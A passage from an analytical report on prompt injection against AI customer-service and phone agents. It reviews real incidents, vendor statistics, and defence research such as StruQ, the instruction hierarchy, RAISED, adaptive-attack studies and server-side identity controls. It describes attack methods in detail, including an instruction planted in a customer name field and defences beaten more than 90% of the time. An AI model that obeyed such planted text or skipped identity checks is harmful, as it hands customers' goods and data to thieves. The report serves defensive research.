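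Accidental leaks also complicate tests like Willie Zhang's. If an agent recites its prompt during an attack, the tester must compare the result with ordinary calls to know whether the attack caused the leak. A rate of one leak in 6,088 calls would hardly affect such a test, but one in 21 transfers could.

### Flaws that bypass the conversation

*Rogue Agent*, published by the security company Varonis in July 2026, describes a weakness in Google's Dialogflow CX, a platform for building voice and text agents. It is a borderline case for this report because the attack uses added code rather than speech or caller data. Someone with permission to edit one agent could take control of others in the same Google Cloud project by adding code to an environment the agents shared. The attacker could then read customers' conversations and make an agent ask for a password in words the attacker had written.

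The agent would have seemed hijacked to customers, but the attack didn't use speech or caller identity data. The attacker's code supplied the reply directly, without having to persuade the model, so even a model that perfectly separated data from instructions wouldn't have prevented the attack.

The flaw affected only businesses that used a feature for adding their own code. According to The Hacker News, the attacker would realistically have been a malicious insider or someone who had taken over a developer's account. Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025, and Google released a first fix in April 2026 and a complete one in June. In Axios's *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026), Google said it knew of no customer compromise. Varonis knew of none either, but found that Google's logs did not record the tampering, so a past attack could have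 left little trace.

Another exposure involving a voice agent came from flaws in the platform, not from anything callers did. *AI Debt Collection Flaws* (Marc David, 2026) summarises researcher Eaton Zveare's findings about Credit Nirvana, an Indian debt collection platform. Its developers had left a secret key in the web code of its AI call centre, and the key gave access to 315,000 call recordings. A separate login flaw exposed 6.6 million accounts, some with identity cards and full credit reports. The company fixed both flaws on 2 June 2026, the day it learned of them, and David found no report that anyone else had used them.

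### The search for confirmed losses

A limited search of news and other web pages to early December 2026 found no confirmed case of a caller manipulating an AI phone agent into losing money or leaking customer data. Praetorian's profile-name attack and the bunq bank transfer worked on real systems, but security testers carried them out, and neither involved a phone call.

The closest confirmed case took place by text chat. In spring 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts through an AI-assisted account recovery tool. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video in which an attacker asks Meta's support chatbot to link someone else's account to a new email address. The system then sent a password reset code to that address. One of the accounts taken over had belonged to the Obama White House.

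Meta reported 20,225 people as potentially affected, according to SecurityWeek. This is an upper limit because some account owners may have reset their own passwords. Attackers could not log in to accounts with two-factor authentication.

Many news reports described the attack as tricking a chatbot, but Meta's letter to Nebraska's attorney general, *Incident Notification* (2026), attributed it to a bug in separate code. According to the letter, the AI tool worked as intended, but the bug kept the system from checking whether the email address belonged to the account. If so, the attackers didn't need to be persuasive, because the system would have sent a reset link to any address they gave. The attack combined impersonation with a missing check, and a phone agent connected to the same reset function would have had the same weakness. Meta switched the tool off and planned to repair the check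 before bringing it back.

A milder case involved speech but not a telephone. In 2025, the fast-food chain Taco Bell was using AI to take orders at more than 500 drive-throughs. United Nations University's *A Bold Leap into AI and a Quick Course Correction* recounts a widely shared prank in which a customer ordered 18,000 cups of water. The order contained no hidden instruction, and ordinary software could have rejected it as too large.

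### Why the absence of confirmed cases proves little

Companies often have no duty to disclose this kind of attack. Meta wrote to state attorneys general because strangers may have had access to people's personal data. If a phone agent sends a customer's desk to a thief or pays a refund to the wrong person, the business may be able to settle privately with the customer.

The recordings usually stay private too. Earlier in 2026 a hacker stole the personal data of more than six million people from the Dutch phone company Odido, after calling a human support agent and capturing the agent's login details on a fake web page. Dutch police later released a reconstruction of the call, with the hacker's real voice, to get the public's help in identifying the hacker. Whittaker (2026), in *How a phone call allowed a hacker to steal millions of people's personal data*, calls the release "a rare public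 disclosure". Police seldom have the same reason to release recordings of smaller frauds.

A business may also fail to recognise an injection when it has the evidence. Suppose the thief talks the shop's agent into skipping the identity check. The order system then records an ordinary address change, and when Helen complains, the shop will probably log the case as delivery fraud or a stolen account. Someone would have to compare the recording with the system prompt and the tool calls to discover that the agent broke its rules. If the attack used altered audio against a speech-to-speech agent, even the transcript might look normal.

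Attacks can go undetected for weeks even when the damage is extensive. Gizmodo reports that, according to Meta's filing, the Instagram breach began on 17 April 2026 and Meta discovered it on 31 May. By then, instructions were circulating on Telegram and attackers had defaced well-known accounts. Refund fraud through a phone agent could be harder to detect, because the attacker has no reason to draw attention to it.

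Still, the lack of reported cases is some evidence that large, public attacks of this kind have not been common. If an easy method worked on many companies' phone agents, criminals would probably share it, as they did with the Instagram method, and some victims would complain publicly. But small frauds could be happening regularly without appearing in the public record.

### Where the incident percentages come from

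Companies that sell AI security products or phone agents often fill this gap with statistics. One widely repeated figure is that 88% of organisations have had security incidents involving AI agents. Shadow AI Watch traces it to a February report by Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing AI agents. The survey had 919 participants, and the 88% covers "confirmed or suspected" incidents.

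The figure also has little to do with hostile callers. Intelligibberish's *88% of Organizations Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) describes cases from the report in which agents gained unauthorised write access to databases or tried to send out sensitive data. According to the article, the agents were working as designed in situations nobody had anticipated, not responding to prompts injected by outside attackers.

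The number has changed as other sites have repeated it. CallSphere, which sells voice agents, says in its *Dark Reading* article that the news site Dark Reading surveyed 500 security leaders and found that 88% of organisations had "at least one security incident" in their first year of using agents. It doesn't mention suspected cases. The article also credits Dark Reading with finding that only 29% of enterprises have security measures designed for agents. Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* attributes a similar 29% figure to a report by the network equipment company Cisco. It seems more likely that someone combined figures from different reports and gave them the wrong source than that two surveys produced the same pair of numbers by coincidence.

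Other surveys give very different results. The table compares Gravitee's figure with figures from the research firm Gartner (2025), the industry group Cloud Security Alliance (2026) and the security vendor NeuralTrust (*The State of AI Agent Security 2026*, 2026).

| Survey | Share | What the share counts |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitee | 88% | Organisations with a confirmed or suspected security incident involving AI agents |
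| Cloud Security Alliance | 65% | Respondents reporting an incident related to AI agents in the past year |
| Gartner | 32% | Security leaders reporting an attack on an AI application through its prompt |
| NeuralTrust | 20% | Organisations with at least one breach related to AI agents |

Much of the spread among the four figures probably comes from differences in the questions. Suspected incidents are far more common than breaches, and an attack may fail. Gartner's question comes closest to prompt injection, but its figure includes failed attacks. None of the four figures is specific to phone agents.

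Lacuna IT says in an article on contact centres that prompt injection "shows up" in over 73% of production AI systems. It attributes the figure to security audits but does not say whose. It also does not specify whether the auditors found a weakness in those systems or evidence of real attacks, and a weakness would be much less surprising.

CallSphere's *Voice Agent Jailbreaks 2026* (2026) advertises attack-testing data from more than four million real voice agent calls and concludes that models' built-in safeguards miss most attempts to make them break their rules. But it gives no number of attacks and no success rate. Hamming AI, a testing company, reportedly analysed the four million calls. The only Hamming work in the article's source list is a post about one companion app, Grok's Ani, and that post can't support a claim about millions of business calls.

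Measurements of actual traffic avoid some of the problems with surveys. Check Point Research (2026) reports that detections of longer malicious payloads rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. Such payloads are typical of indirect injection. But a detector can raise false alarms and miss well-disguised attacks, and a detected payload may have done no harm.

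A useful report on phone agents would give how many calls were examined, how many contained an injection attempt, and how many of those attempts led to a tool call that the business had not authorised. None of these vendors publishes all three numbers. The hotel operator's forum post, which reports one leak in 6,088 calls, comes closer than any of the vendors' reports, although the leak was accidental.

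## Experiments on teaching models to tell data from instructions

Reports from deployed phone agents rarely include attack counts, and none includes a comparison of the same agent with and without a defence. Researchers can make that comparison in the laboratory by running the same attacks before and after adding the defence. They also need to check that the agent still does its ordinary work, because it could resist every attack simply by refusing all requests.

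Nearly all of these experiments use text, and most concern indirect injection.

### Marking untrusted text

The easiest methods to apply change only the prompt. Spotlighting, which Keegan Hines and colleagues proposed in 2024, marks outside text so that the model can treat it differently. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text to keep the model on its task.

How well spotlighting and sandwiching work depends on the model. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, tested both on AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks that Alizadeh and colleagues used for their banking agent. With spotlighting, the attack success rate on Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B fell from 5.8% to 0.9%, but on Google's smaller Gemma-4-12B it rose from 39.5% to 43.9%. Sandwiching lowered the rate on both models, though only to 34.1% on Gemma.

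Marking also lowered Gemma's task performance. Spotlighting reduced the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks it completed from 84.5% to 80.4%. Sandwiching reduced its score on a separate test of tool use over several turns from 57% to 33%.

Sandwiching is a poor fit for a customer line because it repeats the caller's request, so a thief's request would appear in the prompt twice.

### StruQ and the two-channel idea

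*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compares prompt injection to an old telephone fraud. Early payphones signalled that a caller had hung up by sending a 2,600 Hz tone over the same channel as the caller's voice. People could make free calls by playing the tone into the handset, and a toy whistle from a cereal box produced it. Phone companies eventually stopped this by moving control signals to a separate channel.

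StruQ is designed to give a language model a similar separation. Software in front of the model puts the operator's prompt and the outside data into separate parts of the input, with reserved tokens between them. It also deletes anything in the data that imitates those tokens, so an attacker can't fake the boundary.

The model then has to learn what the boundary means. The researchers left half of an ordinary training set unchanged. In the other half, they changed only the examples that included data, adding a second instruction to the data, sometimes after a fake reply that made the first task look finished. The correct answer in the training set always responded to the real prompt, not the added instruction.

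The tests used two small open models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, and attacks that tried to make the model print a fixed phrase. Before training, the best handwritten attack worked 96% of the time on both models. After training, no handwritten attack worked more than 2% of the time. The success rate of attacks that another language model wrote and refined fell from 97% to 9% on Llama and from 100% to 36% on Mistral. Attacks calculated from the model's internals still worked 58% of the time on Llama and 56% on Mistral.

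The training had little effect on ordinary performance. A GPT-4 judge rated Llama's answers better than a reference model's 67.6% of the time with the defence and 67.2% without it. For Mistral, the figure fell from 80.0% without the defence to 78.7% with it.

The comparison with payphones is limited because a StruQ model still receives the prompt and the data as one sequence, and only its training makes it treat them differently. In the phone network, a voice could no longer reach the control channel at all.

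### Ranking the sources of instructions

StruQ has two levels, prompt and data, while the instruction hierarchy, which Eric Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2024, has more. OpenAI's current version gives the highest priority to the system message, followed by the developer's message, the user's message, and the results of tool calls.

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe et al., 2026) defines the rule precisely. B₀ is the set of all possible replies, and Cᵢ is the set of replies that satisfy the instructions at rank i. The model works down from the highest rank. If some replies in Bᵢ₋₁ also belong to Cᵢ, it keeps only those, so Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ. If none do, it ignores the instructions at rank i, so Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁. For example, if the furniture shop's system prompt forbids changing an address before an identity check, no permitted reply can satisfy a caller who demands the change immediately, so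 the model should disregard the demand.

Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini to follow this rule using deliberately simple tasks. For example, a high-ranking message might forbid the model to reveal a PIN, and a short program could check whether it had. A second model, acting as the attacker, wrote a lower-ranking message, tested whether it made GPT-5-Mini break the rule, and revised it several times before GPT-5-Mini's response counted toward its reward. The attacks therefore became harder as GPT-5-Mini improved.

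Some tasks looked forbidden but were harmless, such as a request for a password that the system message had declared public. These taught the model not to refuse everything that mentioned a password. Training without them lowered the average score on tests of needless refusal from 95% to 83%.

Across 16 tests, the share of replies that followed the higher-ranking instruction rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. It rose from 83% to 95% when a user's instructions conflicted with a developer's, as they usually do when a caller presses a phone agent to break a rule. Resistance to a fixed set of prompt injections rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's internal test, but only from 88% to 91% on a public one.

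The model did as well on science and mathematics as it had before the training, but its chat replies got worse. A judge preferred them to those of an older OpenAI model in 66% of comparisons, down from 71%, and a score meant to reflect users' preferences fell from 46% to 40%. A business might notice the decline on a customer phone line.

Training sets for the hierarchy may also have missed a useful kind of conflict. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, distinguish a task's goal, such as summarising a paper, from constraints on it, such as using three bullet points. They found no cases of competing goals in the OpenAI set or a similar one from NVIDIA.

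They built 9,544 such cases from simple text operations. In one, the system message contains an instruction to wrap the user's message in tags, and the user's message contains an instruction to swap uppercase and lowercase letters in the system message. The correct response is to wrap the user's message without following the instruction in it. Similarly, a phone agent should store an instruction found in a name field as text or read it back, without following it.

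The researchers measured conflict resistance, which is a model's performance when instructions conflict divided by its performance when they don't. Training on the new cases raised it by 34.3 percentage points on Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 points on Gemma4-12B, although the tests covered quite different tasks. Average performance without conflicts rose by 1.7 points on Qwen and fell by 1.1 points on Gemma. Some resistance scores went above 100%, meaning the model did better with conflicting instructions than without them. The researchers treat this as a sign of over-defence and suggest adding examples without conflicts.

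### Training that keeps the agent useful

SecAlign trains a model on pairs of replies to inputs that contain an injection. In each pair, one reply answers the legitimate request and the other follows the injection. Training makes the first reply more likely relative to the second. SecAlign++, a later version, uses the original model to produce the replies that answer the legitimate request.

Dhouib and colleagues found that models trained in this way sometimes stopped halfway through legitimate tasks. In one example, an agent had to change a password and could find the verification code with its tools. The original model used the code and finished. The defended model asked the user for the code, although it had been told to work without help. The researchers suggest that training had repeatedly discouraged the model from acting on directions in tool results and had rarely shown it directions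 that it should follow. A phone agent with this habit might ignore a genuine staff note telling it to offer a replacement.

Their alternative, RAISED, uses a frozen copy of the model as the teacher of a second copy, the student:

1. The frozen model invents small tasks with working tools. Many can be completed only by following legitimate guidance in a tool result.
2. It solves the tasks, and a program checks the solutions.
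3. It writes injections and places them in the tool results, without seeing the user's request.
4. The student reads each task either with or without the injections. In both cases it learns to predict what the frozen model would write without them.

At each word or part of a word, q is the frozen model's probabilities for what comes next in the clean version, and p is the student's probabilities in the version it has read. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(q ‖ p), which measures how far p departs from q and is zero when they are identical. A perfect student would behave as though the injection were absent but still use everything else in the tool result.

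The table compares the two methods on Gemma and NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano. AgentDyn is a harder set of tasks in which outside text can contain legitimate instructions as well as attacks. All figures are percentages.

| Model and training | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: ordinary tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
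| Gemma, undefended | 39.5 | 84.5 | 53.4 | 61.7 |
| Gemma, SecAlign++ | 1.1 | 77.3 | 1.0 | 45.6 |
| Gemma, RAISED | 1.0 | 83.5 | 1.6 | 60.0 |
| Nemotron, undefended | 11.7 | 48.5 | 17.6 | 25.0 |
| Nemotron, SecAlign++ | 4.0 | 50.2 | 7.8 | 22.2 |
| Nemotron, RAISED | 0.5 | 50.2 | 1.9 | 25.0 |

On Gemma, both methods stopped nearly all the attacks, but SecAlign++ reduced performance on ordinary tasks far more. Training Nemotron for twice as long with SecAlign++ lowered its attack success rate on AgentDojo to 0.7%, but its score on short programming problems fell from 64.6% to 13.4%. If a supplier reported only attack success, that model could look like an improvement.

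RAISED can't correct mistakes that the original model makes. If the original model tends to misread surnames or skip a step in the identity check, the student model learns to do the same.

### Attackers who adapt

The attacks in that table were fixed in advance and not adjusted to the defended models. Dhouib and colleagues also tried an automated tool that refines its attacks against a particular model. For most combinations of model and defence, the tool never had a first success to build on, so it couldn't improve its attacks. The researchers rightly don't count this as evidence of robustness.

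In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to keep attack success rates near zero. Their automated attackers proposed many versions of an attack, scored the results and used the scores to choose what to try next. The team also held a competition with more than 500 human participants.

The adaptive attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time. AgentDojo's standard attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching, but the adaptive attacks succeeded over 95% of the time. Against Meta SecAlign, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The attack on StruQ worked in every case tried, often by imitating a message from the system. The success rate was above 90% against three of the four classifiers that screen text for injections, and 71% against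 the fourth.

These attackers had advantages a caller would lack. The researchers gave them plenty of computing power and, for the classifiers, the detector's confidence score after each attempt. The aim was to find out whether a defence could fail, not how much effort it would take. A caller hears only the agent's reply and spends minutes on each attempt. But the human participants also had limited feedback, and together they broke every scenario in a selected group, while the automated search broke 69% of them.

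Training looked more effective in OpenAI's test with human attackers. Guo and colleagues hired 127 people to attack GPT-5-Mini and offered bounties, typically $510 to share among those who succeeded at the same task. The workers could revise their attacks as often as they liked. They succeeded in 36.2% of assignments against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, despite making more attempts on the latter. Adding a second model to check the replies lowered the rate to 7.1%.

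The different training methods probably explain part of the contrast. OpenAI's model trained against an attacker that kept adapting to it, while StruQ trained on attacks prepared in advance. Nasr and colleagues argue, from experience with image recognition, that only training against an adapting attacker gives meaningful protection. But the attackers used to test the models also differed, and when OpenAI trained an automated attacker specifically against its improved model, the attacker's success rate gradually rose.

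OpenAI's figures also show that persistence matters. Only 0.4% of individual attempts against the trained model succeeded, but workers made about 52 attempts per assignment. Limiting how often someone can call would make repeated attempts harder.

### The 2026 competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results of the largest public test of indirect injection. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The 41 scenarios covered agents that used business tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen, but no voice agents.

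Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models weren't reliably safer, and the developer's training methods seemed to matter more. Agents that used business tools, the type most like a phone agent, were the most vulnerable overall, at 4.8%.

A success rate per attempt can make a model seem safer than it is. Participants still found at least one working attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Attacks also worked on Meta's SecAlign-70B, one of the 13 models tested, despite its training to resist prompt injection. The organisers' collection of successful attacks includes 217 against it.

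Participants in the competition had some advantages over attackers of a real system, since they could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. But they had only one turn, and in nearly every scenario the agent's reply had to hide what had happened from the user. A thief who plants an instruction in their own customer record and then calls the shop doesn't need to hide it, because the thief is the user. The organisers also switched off the separate filters that some suppliers normally run, so the rates are for the models alone.

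### Screening the caller's speech

A classifier can screen speech before the agent acts on it. The voice AI company Emvo released one that works from the audio, VoiceSHIELD-Small, in March 2026. Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built it on the part of Whisper that converts sound into numerical features. They averaged those features over the whole clip and trained a small network to label the result safe or malicious. The rest of Whisper can write a transcript at the same time.

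The researchers used 6,310 recordings by voice actors, 2,000 of which were attacks such as prompt injection, false claims of authority and requests for passwords. On 947 clips kept back for testing, the classifier missed 7 of 300 malicious clips (2.3%) and wrongly flagged 1 of 647 safe ones. Another table gives the miss rate at the same setting as 2.0%. Each decision took 90 to 120 milliseconds on a mid-range graphics processor, which is fast enough for a conversation. The classifier also doesn't have to wait for a transcript, which would help with speech-to-speech agents.

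Telephone calls would be harder than the test recordings, which were all studio-quality English and included no telephone audio. Background noise affected four of the seven missed clips. The one false alarm involved a non-native accent and two people talking at once, both of which are common on customer calls.

The choice of safe clips may matter even more. The paper's examples are requests to a home assistant, such as setting a timer or asking about the weather. Real callers ask for password resets and refunds, and say they are in a hurry. A classifier that has learned to separate such calls from home assistant requests could constantly flag honest customers.

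Even the published false alarm rate could be a nuisance. If one in 1,000 caller turns were an attack, the classifier would raise about three false alarms for every two attacks it caught. This estimate is based on a single misjudged clip, so the true ratio could be much better or worse.

The test measured whether the classifier labelled clips correctly, not whether it stopped an agent from doing anything, so it has no attack success rate to compare with the results for text. It also did not include audio optimized to fool the classifier, or attackers who could revise their wording after a failure.

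### From text to telephone speech

A cascaded agent can use most of the text methods, because its language model reads a transcript. The operator can give the caller's words the same rank as user messages and customer records the same rank as tool results. A caller also can't speak a reserved token, because speech recognition produces ordinary words.

The ranking helps only if the software puts each piece of text in a channel with the right rank. If an operator inserts customer details into the system prompt, as Retell AI and ElevenLabs allow, an instruction stored in a name field gets the highest rank, and a model that followed the hierarchy perfectly would be more likely to obey it. It is safer to supply the name as a tool result or through another channel that the model has learned to treat as data.

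The transcript is harder to divide into instructions and data. Helen may ask for an address change, dictate the new address and read out a text message from the courier, all in one turn. Her request is an instruction, while the address and the message are data, so the operator can't mark the whole transcript as one or the other. Asking for the address separately and saving only the answer would help.

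A speech-to-speech agent can receive the caller's request, a spelled-out name, a voicemail playing nearby and the voice of another person in the room in a single audio stream, so even who is speaking may be unclear. Markers can show where the audio starts and stops, but not which words inside it are requests. Chen and colleagues note in the AudioHijack paper that audio can serve as data and instructions at the same time, and they consider models that accept audio particularly vulnerable for this reason.

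A limited search found no 2026 research on ranking or separating sources within audio models, though some may exist. A speech-to-speech agent still receives the records it looks up as text, so training on the hierarchy could protect against injections in them. It is less clear whether a model that has learned the ranking from written conflicts applies it equally well when one side is spoken, and the training studies described here did not test that.

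### What the ranking leaves open

The hierarchy places users above tool results on the assumption that the user is the person the agent serves. On the shop's line, the user is whoever has called. Suppose staff have added a note to Helen's record saying the agent must not change her address by phone. The model receives the record as a tool result, so if the thief asks for the change and the system prompt doesn't mention such notes, the thief's request outranks the note.

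The shop could tell the agent in the system prompt to obey security notes. It would then have to keep customers from writing in the notes field, or the thief could add a note of their own.

The ranking also settles only conflicts between instructions. A rule that only Helen may change her address doesn't conflict with a caller's claim to be Helen, so the model still has to decide whether the claim is true. Better training could make the agent follow the shop's identity check more faithfully, but a thief who knew the answers would still pass.

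### How far to rely on training

Training is valuable because much of a call is free conversation, which fixed rules can't fully control. Software can refuse an unauthorised address change, but no one can list in advance every sentence that would help a thief. In the card-line tests by Meyer and colleagues, agents often helped callers work out which identity detail was wrong. Limiting the agents' tools would not have prevented this, because no tool call was involved. The agents also gave in to insistent callers, which is a type of conflict between user and operator in which Guo and colleagues measured a clear improvement.

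Deployed products provide some support for this. OpenAI reports that most attacks it knows of that try to extract private information from ChatGPT fail because safety training makes the model refuse, but it gives no rate. It also describes an email attack that outside researchers reported in 2025, which worked in half of the trials when the user made one particular request.

The argument against relying on training is that its failures are hard to predict. A defence can block every attack in a standard test but fail against an attacker who studies it for a day. A business that rents a model usually can't retrain it and may not know how the supplier trained it. Spotlighting had opposite effects on Gemma and Qwen, so results for one model may not hold for another.

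The harm also depends on what the system does after the model makes a mistake. If the shop's server carries out any address change the agent requests, even a 0.5% success rate could send some customers' furniture to thieves. Dziemian and colleagues recommend limiting what agents can do and keeping untrusted input away from decisions about which action to take. CaMeL and other designs that enforce their rules outside the model take this approach. Training the model would still reduce the number of bad requests those controls had to stop.

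## Controls outside the model: fixed fields, identity checks and tool limits

Training makes a model harder to fool, but some attacks will still succeed, so an operator also needs controls that hold when the model does what an attacker wants. At an OWASP conference in November 2026, Cardinale (2026), who created the practice agent VoiceGoat, argued that a voice agent's security boundaries must lie in the infrastructure around the model, not only in its instructions. Cardinale judges each control by asking, "would this survive a fully compromised LLM?" A server that refuses address changes until the caller passes an identity check would meet this test, while a system prompt that tells the model to refuse them would not.

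OpenAI gives similar advice and describes attacks in terms of sources, which are ways to influence the agent, and sinks, which are capabilities that become dangerous in the wrong context. On the furniture shop's line, the caller's speech and the delivery note are sources, and the tool that changes addresses is a sink. The shop can't remove the sources without closing the phone line, so it has to guard the address tool. OpenAI recommends giving the agent the same controls that a human employee would work under in that job.

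Both are design arguments, and neither includes a trial on phone agents. Researchers have measured some of the individual controls, though mostly with honest callers.

### The controls in the order of a call

Suppose the shop rebuilds its agent on this principle. The agent enters identity details in a form, where each value has its own field with a fixed type and a maximum length. For example, an order number must be eight digits, and a postcode must fit the British pattern. The software rejects anything else, and the agent asks again. Keypad entry is stricter still, because it bypasses speech recognition. *Layered caller verification for LiveKit SIP calls* (Campbell, 2026) describes a setting that makes callers key in a PIN before they reach the agent. An eight-digit field has no room for an instruction, but a name field has to be looser because real names vary so much.

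Ordinary code then compares the values with the customer's record. Some designs leave this comparison to the model. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a test of customer-service agents, the agent's instructions require it to look up the customer and check that the caller can give two of four details, such as a date of birth and an address. The model therefore has the right answers in its context before the caller has proved their identity, and the only safeguard against revealing them is another line in the prompt. When Li and colleagues stopped agents from reading raw records in the Aegis experiments, identity bypasses and data leaks fell to zero.

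The code also has to find the right record. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the customer in each of 87 simulated retail tasks a namesake with the same zip code. The test's original lookup tool returned only the first match. When the namesake came first, 13 agents changed the wrong person's account in about a quarter of conversations and revealed some of that person's data in more than 90%. Two newer models changed the wrong account in about a fifth of conversations.

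Zhao and colleagues then replaced the tool with one that returned no record until the customer gave a street that matched. If the customer was truthful, the agent could not change or reveal the namesake's account. Agents completed 66.5% of tasks, compared with 66.0% when there was no namesake, so the check did not measurably reduce task completion. A different version showed the agent both records with the house numbers masked. It prevented most wrong changes, but in nearly two thirds of the relevant conversations the agent read out the namesake's street while asking which address was right. The customers in these tests were honest and knew their own street, but the researchers point out that the check would also accept anyone else who knew it.

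After the comparison, the code returns only "verified" or "not verified" to the model. The utility line that Meyer and colleagues built works almost this way. Its verification tool takes an account number, a full name and one further detail, such as the amount of the last bill. If they don't all match, the tool returns the number of attempts left but not which detail was wrong, and it locks after three failures. A thief therefore can't use it to test stolen details one at a time. The model can still guess aloud which detail was wrong, but it has no information to base the guess on.

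Once a caller has passed the identity check, the server stores the account number with the call and adds it to every later tool call. The address tool then has a field for the new address but no field for the customer's identity. *EREBOTS 4.0* (2026), which describes software for building conversational assistants, does this by overwriting the user ID in each tool call with the one from the logged-in session. The model can't reach another customer's record, whatever it puts in the tool call.

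This step also prevents errors that occur without an attack. *Natural-Language Zero-Knowledge Verification via Skeptical MCP Tools* (2026) reports 300 tool calls that left out the user's identity when the model had to supply it, and 20 with made-up placeholders. When the prompt included the correct identity, two models copied it correctly every time, and a third, Llama, did so in 113 of 118 calls. Five errors in 118 would still be too many for a shop that takes thousands of phone calls.

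Each tool also independently checks the caller's verification status. Before verification, the agent can give opening hours, run the identity check or transfer the call. Afterwards, it can also read and change only that customer's orders, within limits the shop has set. In Campbell's sample code, a successful check sets a flag on the server, but this offers no protection unless the other tools require the flag before they run.

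Business rules can go in the same place. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes a program that checked every proposed change in a simulated airline's customer service against the airline's rules. The program refused 33 tool calls, including 14 cancellations that the rules didn't allow. The share of conversations with a wrongful change fell by 19 percentage points and the share of tasks completed rose by 15, although the confidence intervals were wide (8 to 30 and 4 to 26 points).

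*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller gain from a system called FORGE. Averaged over three models, the completion rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and barely changed on retail tasks. When FORGE blocked a call, it returned the reason so the agent could correct the mistake. Neither study's airline tests included an attacker, so the gains come from catching the agents' own errors. Some of FORGE's airline rules also depend on the customer's stated reason for cancelling, so a dishonest customer could give a false reason that qualifies.

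The shop can require staff approval or confirmation through a second channel, usually a one-time code sent by text message, for actions that are hard to undo, such as redirecting a desk that is already on the van. The code must go to the number on the customer's record. The description of Campbell's sample refers to the number on file, but the program sends the code to the number the call came from, so a thief calling from their own phone and claiming to be Helen would receive it. Meta's account recovery tool had much the same fault when it sent reset codes to email addresses that attackers had supplied.

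Staff who approve an action should see the server's record of the identity check, because the agent's summary of the call may be wrong. Attackers can fool staff too, as the theft of customer data from the phone company Odido showed.

### A caller whose name contains a sentence

Suppose the thief gives the name Helen Marsh and immediately claims that the shop has already confirmed the caller's identity.

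In the shop's old agent, speech recognition transcribes the thief's whole answer, and a tool saves it as the customer's name in a field that accepts any text. The platform then inserts the saved text into the name placeholder in the next prompt, so the thief's claim appears among the operator's instructions. If the model treats the claim as true, it skips the identity check and requests the address change. The address tool accepts any order number, so the desk goes to the thief.

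The rebuilt agent has a name field that takes letters, spaces, hyphens and apostrophes, up to 40 characters. The thief's answer is too long, so the software rejects it without storing it, and the agent asks for the name again. A short sentence might fit, but the comparison would then fail because no customer has that name. The software also never pastes the field into a prompt, so a sentence stored there can't gain the operator's authority that way.

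However, a fixed field doesn't keep the sentence out of the transcript or audio that the model receives, and a persuasive sentence may work without entering a field. If it leads the model to request the address change, the address tool rejects the request because the server has no record of a successful identity check for this call. That rejection is the control that meets Cardinale's test, because it doesn't depend on how the model interprets the sentence.

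Tool limits don't stop a fooled model from telling the thief that the address has changed, or from revealing anything already in its context. If the platform loaded Helen's record while the phone was ringing, the record is already in that context and tool limits can't protect it.

### A false phone number in the right format

Now suppose the thief gives Helen's real phone number, either aloud or by forging the caller ID.

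The field accepts the number because it has the right length and contains only digits. The code finds an exact match in Helen's record. If the shop treats a matching number as proof of identity, the code returns "verified". The server then attaches Helen's account number to the call and the address tool changes the address, so the thief gets the desk even though every control worked as designed.

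A format limits what a value can contain, but it can't show who supplied the value. Tighter formats wouldn't help, because the fault is in the shop's rule about what counts as proof.

A one-time code works well here. The shop texts it to the number on Helen's record, and the caller keys it in. Forging a caller ID changes the number the shop's system displays but doesn't redirect Helen's texts, so the code goes to her and not the thief. Ordinary software compares the digits, so the check doesn't depend on the model. The text also warns Helen that someone is trying to use her account.

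The thief could still ring Helen first, pretend to be the shop and talk her into reading out the code. Anyone holding her unlocked phone would also pass the check. For an expensive order, the shop could also email her and wait a few hours before acting. The support for these measures comes from how phone networks deliver messages, not from trials with voice agents.

### Six design patterns

Identity checks keep unauthorized callers out of an account, but they don't stop an instruction that a stranger has planted in a legitimate caller's record, as in the two-cent transfer to a bunq customer. Several designs address this by controlling what outside text can influence.

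*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger a consequential action. The paper describes six ways to achieve this, each of which makes the agent somewhat less useful.

| Pattern | How it limits the model | What the agent loses |
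|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and doesn't see the results | Any request that isn't on the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its sequence of tool calls before it reads outside data | The ability to change course after reading |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that don't divide up this way |
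| Dual model | One model uses tools but never reads outside text; another reads it but has no tools | Decisions that depend on the details of the text |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then handles the outside data | Tasks whose steps the model can't write in advance |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's words before the model writes its reply | Replies that depend on how the user put the question |

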